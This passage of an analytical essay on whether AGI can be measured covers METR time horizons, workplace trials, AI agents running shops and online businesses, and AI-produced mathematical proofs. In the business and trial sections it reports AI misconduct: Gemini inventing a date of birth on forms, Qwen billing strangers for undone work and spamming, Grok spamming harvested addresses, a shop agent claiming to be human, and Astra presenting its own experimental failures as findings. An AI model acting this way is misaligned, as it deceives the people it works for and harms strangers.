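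METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated program does qualify, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

### How firm the horizons are

The task suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

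Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, treated even the corrected number as uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and adds that the times humans need for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. By May, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The Chinese outlet Huxiu reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could work for 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. At the start of that month, METR's list had no figure for Astra and had not changed since May. The numbers closely match those for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon rose a little above 63 minutes when METR made its correction. Huxiu probably attributed the older model's results to Astra.

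METR has since enlarged its suite and published a new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays an account by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is more than three times the figure in Huxiu. According to the same account, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

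Two outside analyses test how much such trends depend on METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates of how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, since a task that defeats many professionals is harder than the successful times suggest. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 12 hours into about 5 or 28. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend itself.

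In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty for AI. Across 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart.

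The trend in METR's chart is more reliable than any single estimate, so readers can use the chart to judge whether AI is improving fast at software tasks, but not whether a particular model can do 12 hours' work or 30.

The chart is also about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. A model therefore has no single time horizon, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

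### Why the trials disagree

Task length alone does not explain why AI did better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. A GDPval task takes a professional about 7 hours on average, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took about 29. But GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks was under two and a half hours, so if only length mattered, it should have struggled on GDPval too. It won or tied more than a third of the time.

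The results depend heavily on how the judges decide. GDPval experts choose the better of two documents, so a clear, well-organised memo with one wrong figure could beat a dull but correct one, and one document wins even if both would have needed revision. Judges for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the work, which is closer to Nilsson's "acceptably". This test may be a little unfair to AI, though, because every human project in it was finished and paid for, often no doubt after the client had asked for changes. A second freelancer with one attempt at the same brief would sometimes fail too.

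Differences in tolerance for errors can produce even larger gaps. Suppose a project has 30 parts and an AI gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A marker who gives credit for each part will award about 90 per cent. A client who needs every part to be right will accept only about 4 per cent of such projects (0.9³⁰). An AI that checks its work will do better, but only if it finds its mistakes.

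Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. Hong and colleagues report that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

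In one of its failures, Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra would still earn points on a rubric for running the experiment and writing it up, but its conclusion was wrong, and a manager who trusted it would have been worse off than with no experiment.

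Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models on the remaining tasks and found that neither of those two, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for employees.

The trials also differ in how much a person has done before the AI starts. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. An employee who already knows the project would often be quicker. GDPval's professionals chose the task, gathered the files and wrote the request, which is a good part of the job in an office. Lighthill complained of the same kind of hidden human help in chess programs, though they had much more of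 it.

A worker who gets an unclear brief can ask for clarification. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's previous model, told to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers, worked for 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Asking showed better judgement, but a model can get credit for it in a trial only if someone is there to answer.

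METR's November report included work of this less tidy kind. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

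In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tidy tests and real work is enormous. He compares data on research work inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend based on general benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (which would be about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

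The ratios are less reliable than they look, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction rather than a METR measurement, and because real work may include requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. But METR's own findings show the same pattern, though less dramatically. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

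### Whether passing would show AGI

*Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is no longer whether it can think but whether it can "hold down a job". There are good reasons for this view. Wages, profits and the balance of power between workers and owners depend on what machines do, whatever people call them. People also don't usually hold a worker's training against her, and nobody considers a surgeon unintelligent because she spent years learning surgery.

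The surgeon's training, however, is also evidence of her general ability to learn. She learned from a few thousand cases at most, and she could have become a lawyer instead. When an AI does surgical paperwork well, it may be because its developers collected a great many examples of surgical paperwork. OpenAI attributes Astra's office skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". This is François Chollet's old objection, applied to jobs. A system trained this way for every occupation on the list, but unable to learn a new one, would be extremely broad applied AI, even if it met the wording of the OpenAI Charter.

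OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a computer security test that uses known software flaws. Because models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The newer flaws may have been harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. Even so, Astra's first score would have been a very poor predictor of its performance on the next month's work.

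Yet Astra doesn't fit the objection very well, because the objection implies a system that is good at its job but slow to learn. Astra worked out the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person, but then failed at Epoch's routine work. For current models, working out a small, consistent world with a definite goal seems to be easier than knowing what a colleague would consider a good chart, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

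Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, judges Claude Fable 5.2 against "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he accepts that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. The trials in this section have the same limit. A system that passed them all could replace a great deal of labour but would still not have passed Nilsson's test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

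Nilsson's test, taken literally, measures learning better than it appears to, because jobs change. A bookkeeper gets new software and a new tax code, and some of the occupations on any list from 2005 have turned into something else. To keep its jobs through such changes, a single system would have to learn. But if its developers train a new version every few months and testers switch to that version, the result measures the developers' work as well as the system's.

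A trial could distinguish AGI from applied AI. Testers would give an AI system and a newly hired person the same ordinary job for six months. The system could keep notes, but nobody would retrain it or adjust its software. Testers would change some of the procedures halfway through and count how many corrections each needed in the first month, in the last month, and just after the change. A good new employee needs fewer corrections by the last month. A system that still needed as many as in the first would be a useful tool that somebody had to supervise, even if it had done better than the employee in its first week.

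## What AI in practical use shows

Nobody has run that six-month trial, but people already use AI in laboratories, taxis, offices and shops. Customers there decide what to ask for, mistakes cost somebody money, and developers can't train a system in advance for everything that will come up. However, products also succeed or fail because of their price, the law or their marketing, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the result.

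### Specialised systems that work

AlphaFold and Waymo's driverless taxis are two of the clearest successes of applied AI, and neither is general. In 2020, John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. They reported in *Nature* the next year that AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

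In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis with the record of human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo makes the job easier by operating only in areas it has mapped in detail, and the cars can request advice from remote staff. The aircraft landing system that Lighthill praised similarly depended on a clear runway.

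Driving is most of a taxi driver's job, so Waymo shows that a machine can largely take over an occupation without being general. In theory, engineers could do the same for one occupation after another until machines did most paid work. But Google started the project in 2009, and the public could not ride without a human driver until 2020, even then only around Phoenix. Repeating that effort for hundreds of occupations would be slow and expensive, which is a practical reason to want a system that can learn new jobs by itself.

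### General models in ordinary use

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60 per cent do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November 2026, found that 16 per cent of US employees use AI at work every day and 53 per cent use it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit from AI.

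How widely a model is used is weak evidence of how capable or general it is. A model that could do a company's accounts perfectly would have no users there if the company's lawyers did not allow client data to leave the company. Nearly every office uses spreadsheets, and a model could become just as common by being good at one task, such as tidying up emails.

Profit is an even less direct measure of AI's ability. If ten law firms all use AI to halve the cost of reviewing contracts and then compete by cutting their fees, their clients gain but the firms' profits may not change. McKinsey's profit figure was roughly flat, although models had improved a great deal. On the office tasks in GDPval, for example, OpenAI's score nearly doubled in the last few months of 2025. Perhaps those improvements didn't matter much to companies, or companies had not yet made use of them, and the profit figure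 is consistent with either explanation.

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. In August 2025, users of the Claude app gave an instruction and left the model to complete the task in 39 per cent of conversations, up from 27 per cent eight months earlier. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their software, 77 per cent of use was automation. By November 2025, augmentation was again more common than automation in the app, at 52 per cent to 45 per cent.

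These figures are a year old and come from one company, so they are a poor guide to how people use today's agents. They also measure how often people delegate, but not how much they hand over each time. A company whose software sends Claude 10,000 invoices to sort by supplier has delegated 10,000 tasks, but each is tiny and a person designed the process. A manager who hands over a month-long project and checks it every Friday has delegated far more, although a survey might count this as working together.

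### AI agents in charge of a business

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's head of AI, proposed a new Turing test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by selling things online. Running a business is a good field test of autonomy because it involves many kinds of work that nobody can fully list beforehand. Several experimenters have given AI agents real businesses to run, usually with much less than $100,000.

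Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The AI agents running them chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to do physical work such as restocking.

Anthropic reported that, at first, the agent running a small shop in its office lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let mischievous employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*).

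Andon Labs tried something harder in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to turn a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Luna orders stock, sets prices, hires staff and schedules their shifts, and it has access to the bank account, email and security cameras. Customers talk to it through a telephone receiver in the shop. People do the physical work, and Fortune (2026) notes that they are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

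About four months later, just under $62,000 of the money remained, according to Schäfer's article *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on a report in Der Spiegel. The shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 products, and its use of Anthropic's models had cost about $26,000. On average, each product therefore brought in about $31 and cost about $32.50 in computing, not counting rent, wages or the price of the goods.

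The computing bill reflects prices more than Luna's ability. If the cost of running a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same work would cost about $6,500 after one year. Luna's mistakes are better evidence of its ability. It charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25. The staff also overruled its plan to omit price tags and make customers ask for each price by telephone.

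Luna also forgot a lateness policy it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. After being reminded of the policy, Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

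It is unclear how much of the shop the AI Luna runs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. But he also called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. Schäfer adds that Luna negotiates terms with local artists and traders who sell their work in the shop.

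Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems. Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, managed it with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May Mona had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Mona had arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

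Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's memory. Once an old order no longer fits in the text the model can read, Mona forgets having placed it. Hendrycks and colleagues found a weakness in GPT-5 similar to the one that wasted the café's money, so the two kinds of evidence support each other. Better software might fix much of the problem, just as a person with a terrible memory can run a stockroom by checking a written list before each order.

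AlphaFold and Waymo's taxis each do one thing extremely well, whereas Luna and Mona do dozens of things, several of them badly. A single general-purpose model can now attempt tasks as different as hiring a barista, getting a permit and haggling with a potter. This is progress in breadth, although neither agent performs well enough to be put in charge of a business.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

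Andon Labs' largest trial began on 30 November 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

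The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that all 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little. Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that really had done nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business ability over such a short period. Claude was the only model that sold steadily, mainly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders.

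Claude's five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711, much of it on advertising, for a loss of $1,013. Of the people who clicked on their advertisements, 1.7 per cent bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, Claude's businesses would have made about 26 sales and come within about $70 of breaking even, assuming that the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

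The losses are hard to interpret because no people ran businesses under the same rules. Most people given $1,000 and three days would probably lose money too, and about a fifth of new US businesses close within a year. Andon Market's losses are also hard to interpret, since many human shopkeepers lose money in their first few months in an expensive neighbourhood, although few would forget staff rules they had written themselves.

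The models also differed in what they would do without a person. Astra declined to agree to websites' terms for its businesses and asked for a person's help 21 times. Claude refused to enter a false date of birth on a form. Gemini twice made one up, and so completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. Gemini would seem the most autonomous to an observer who counted only finished tasks, partly because it gave false information. An owner could remove some of these obstacles by signing the forms in advance, without making the models any more capable.

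Agents with fewer rules behaved worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and then it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Meta's Muse paused its own work for more than 40 hours.

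Finding customers seems harder for these agents than making a product. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a model that ran a live phone app for 24 hours. The model made several legitimate improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and the number of users rose only from 61 to 66. A new business may need months to earn people's trust, far longer than a program needs to check whether code works.

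Even a profit would be limited evidence of AGI, because an agent that ran a thousand vending machines profitably might be useless at anything else. Suleyman's test has the same weakness, since an agent could pass it by making a million dollars from one lucky product. One agent succeeding in many unrelated businesses, without anyone adjusting it for each, would be stronger evidence.

### Whether AGI would be a milestone

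Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a clear success at building AGI would matter less than people expect. They made the case in "AGI is not a milestone", a 2025 essay on their blog, AI Snake Oil, shortly after OpenAI's o3 model prompted claims that AGI had arrived. If AGI is so momentous, they asked, why could nobody tell whether it had been built? They concluded that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

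Their main reason is that an invention changes the economy only as people adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay they wrote the same year, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. In the essay, "normal" means that AI will spread in a similar way, not that its effects will be small. A company that buys an excellent model still has to connect it to company records, change how people work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

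The usual reply is that a sufficiently autonomous AI could do much of the reorganising itself, which electricity could not do in a factory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 of a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee. Companies hire people in weeks without first redesigning the business. An AI that could read the manuals, ask colleagues questions and learn the job would need little more preparation than a person.

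How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on how much of the delay is work that AI can do. Suppose a hospital takes ten years to adopt AI, with eight spent choosing systems, connecting records and training staff, and two spent waiting for regulators. If AI does the eight years of work in one, adoption takes three years. Better AI cannot bring that below two years unless the regulators also speed up.

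AI-run companies might avoid the problem of adoption, since a new business has no old habits to change. The trials by Andon Labs are a small test of this idea, and so far they support Narayanan and Kapoor. Besides making its own mistakes, Luna failed to get a permit for the shop's awning and sign, and the online agents ran into forms that require a legal person. These obstacles come from outside the business, and greater intelligence would remove only some of them.

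The disagreement also depends on what "AGI" means. Google DeepMind's definition does not require autonomy, so people would still have to put a system that met it to use, and Narayanan and Kapoor are very probably right that little would change right away. The OpenAI Charter sets a higher standard because it covers most economically valuable work, and installing AI in companies is such work. A system that met this standard could do much of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

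Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about AGI's effects on society, which leaves open whether AGI makes sense as a research goal. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 carried no passengers and changed very few lives that year, but it was a milestone for people trying to fly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that anyone on the beach could see the aeroplane leave the ground, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what achieving AGI would look like.

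## New solutions and explanations produced by AI

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computation, thinks AGI would be a machine that creates knowledge, as scientists do. This is the most demanding reading of the goal, since a system could do every office task in GDPval without having a new idea. Whether AI could create knowledge used to be a mostly theoretical question, but since May 2026 AI has produced hundreds of new results in mathematics that can be compared with Deutsch's argument.

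### Deutsch's argument

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) uses the word "thinking" only for processes that can create explanations. He thinks prehistoric people already had this ability, because they needed it to imitate one another. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in wood and collect dry kindling can't make a fire just by repeating his movements. She has to guess what he is trying to do and how each step helps, then drop the guesses that turn out to be wrong. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that all new knowledge comes from guessing and criticising the guesses. He argues that Bayesian updating, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs as evidence comes in, isn't enough because it can only adjust or choose among existing guesses.

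Deutsch uses chess to argue that AGI differs in kind from other software. Engineers improved chess programs by confining them ever more closely to moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could learn chess too, but it might decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, invent a new game, or refuse to play. In *Creative blocks*, an essay for Aeon magazine, he describes what distinguishes human brains as "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch concluded that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

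If Deutsch is right, no fixed test can detect AGI, because a tester has to decide beforehand what counts as success, whereas a thinking machine would form and revise its own objectives. He would therefore abandon the usual method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, he also objects to fixed tests because an observer can't tell from a program's behaviour how much of its knowledge it created and how much came from its makers. ARC Prize ran into this problem when it found signs that models had practised on puzzles like its own.

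The recent results in mathematics count against part of this argument. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers to problems they can check, and such models have found things that nobody knew. Deutsch can't easily dismiss mathematics as a special case, because he says in *Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview, that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology. He could still reply that a proof is not always an explanation, or that people chose the problems.

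The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch's response to a scenario proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. In the scenario, a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and explains why it picked that problem and how it found the solution. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. But he objected to the idea that thinking turns "prompts into output", as a language model does. He said human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

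Altman's case isn't a fixed target, since nobody can write down the right theory in advance. However, a language model can give a plausible account of its reasons whether or not the account is true, so the judges would also need a record of how it had worked. Choosing one's own motivations also seems too strict a condition for thinking, since supervisors often assign problems to doctoral students, and nobody concludes that the students who solve them weren't thinking.

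### The Lovelace Test and the artificial scientist

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test, named after Ada Lovelace, who had denied that Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate anything. A program passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The program must also be able to repeat the process, to show that the output was not a fluke.

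The test made sense for programs that people wrote line by line. The designers of a neural network can rarely explain in detail how it arrived at a particular sentence, even a false one, so a model might pass by making a mistake. If a loose explanation is enough, such as "it learned this from its training data", no model could pass. In 2014 Mark Riedl proposed a version in which a judge asks for a creative work that meets certain conditions, such as a story with an alien abduction and a talking cat. Today's models can do that easily, but the story doesn't have to contain a new idea.

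Michael Timothy Bennett's survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) sets a more useful standard, counting a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" can decide which experiments are worth doing, plan them and carry them out. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) adds that the machine should explain its discoveries to people. Few adults could do all this, so Bennett's standard is well above the median adult's ability.

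Creating knowledge can mean at least four things, which an example from arithmetic can illustrate. The sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A student can solve the problem of proving this by using algebra to show that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². Someone else might find a new method, such as drawing the numbers as dots. The drawing also explains the result, because each odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square of dots into the next larger one. Before any of this, somebody had to notice the pattern and choose to ask whether it always holds.

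### Solving problems that people posed

The evidence is strongest for solving problems. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists the result among AI's autonomous contributions to research, although people supplied the question and checked the answer.

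The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo the first. By July 2026 a person working with Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The conjecture itself came from people, and Tao helped with the digestion, which means understanding a result and connecting it to the rest of the field.

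The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP are evidence that AI can do more in mathematics than find single strange objects, such as counterexamples. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas look similar, but for large grids there is a fast way to calculate the determinant, and nobody had found one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in the field "for now". Valiant had supplied the problem, and decades of work by other people had shown why it was hard.

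OpenAI's release of 6 October is the largest set of cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed its 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. It withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported at the time that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People therefore supplied the problems and prompts but apparently gave little further help. An average result used about three hours of computing on OpenAI's top subscription service.

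Paper counts are a poor measure of mathematical progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that the value of AI's contributions is hard to quantify. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) instead ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI does not seem unusually dependent on them. The recent results include work by people with heavy AI assistance as well as by AI systems working alone, so the number of resolved problems does not measure how independently the systems worked.

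### Finding new methods

A solver can succeed with methods that other people invented. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes an account by the mathematician Roman Sauer, who found his own favourite trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and the model used it on two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

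Sauer supplied the trick, and the model found where else it would work. Applying a known idea where nobody expected it to work is still a discovery, even if a critic could call it mere recombination. Sauer remarks that human mathematicians also have only a few tricks and apply them again and again.

OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem goes further by taking a new route to the answer. The problem is whether a computer program could always determine if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no program can do this for whole-number solutions, but the version for fractions remained open. Leech and colleagues explain that people were stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a definition, although it does rely on two other new results from the same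 release.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous case and provides unusually good evidence about the division of labour. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard prediction by at most roughly √*x*. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, with a limit of roughly *x*^(7/8). If *x* is 10²⁴, the weaker limit is about 10²¹ and the Riemann limit is about 10¹², which is a billion times smaller. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI did not get the weaker result by its standard procedure, and they think the result probably took far more than three hours of computing.

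On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. An older argument by Sergei Stepanov had settled a simpler relative of the hypothesis, but it used a tool with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge set the direction by combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem and found the real situation that matched it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". Tens of the later steps amazed him, including Claude's choice of how long a chain of constructions to use in place of Stepanov's tool. His timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so an OpenAI model may also have contributed.

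Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026 Tao expected such a problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador reports that the proof needed no new type of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search. The comparison seems too strong. Deep Blue chose from a short list of legal moves, while a mathematician or a model can try an almost unlimited range of next steps and needs good judgement to find a promising one. A chain of connections between distant areas is also close to the new connection Tao said a proof might need.

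### Whether the proofs explain anything

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every logical step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean had confirmed the proof by the next day. Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose. He first said the written draft was 250,000 pages long, then said this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

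The theorem is therefore certain, but mathematicians do not understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Many of his colleagues consider this a serious gap. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's statement that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

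De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand, share and learn from. Traditionally, anyone with enough training could check a proof for themselves and, in doing so, understand why the theorem is true. Lean code gives certainty without that understanding. They are right about the missing explanation, but "empty" is too harsh. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and all of those now hold without the "if".

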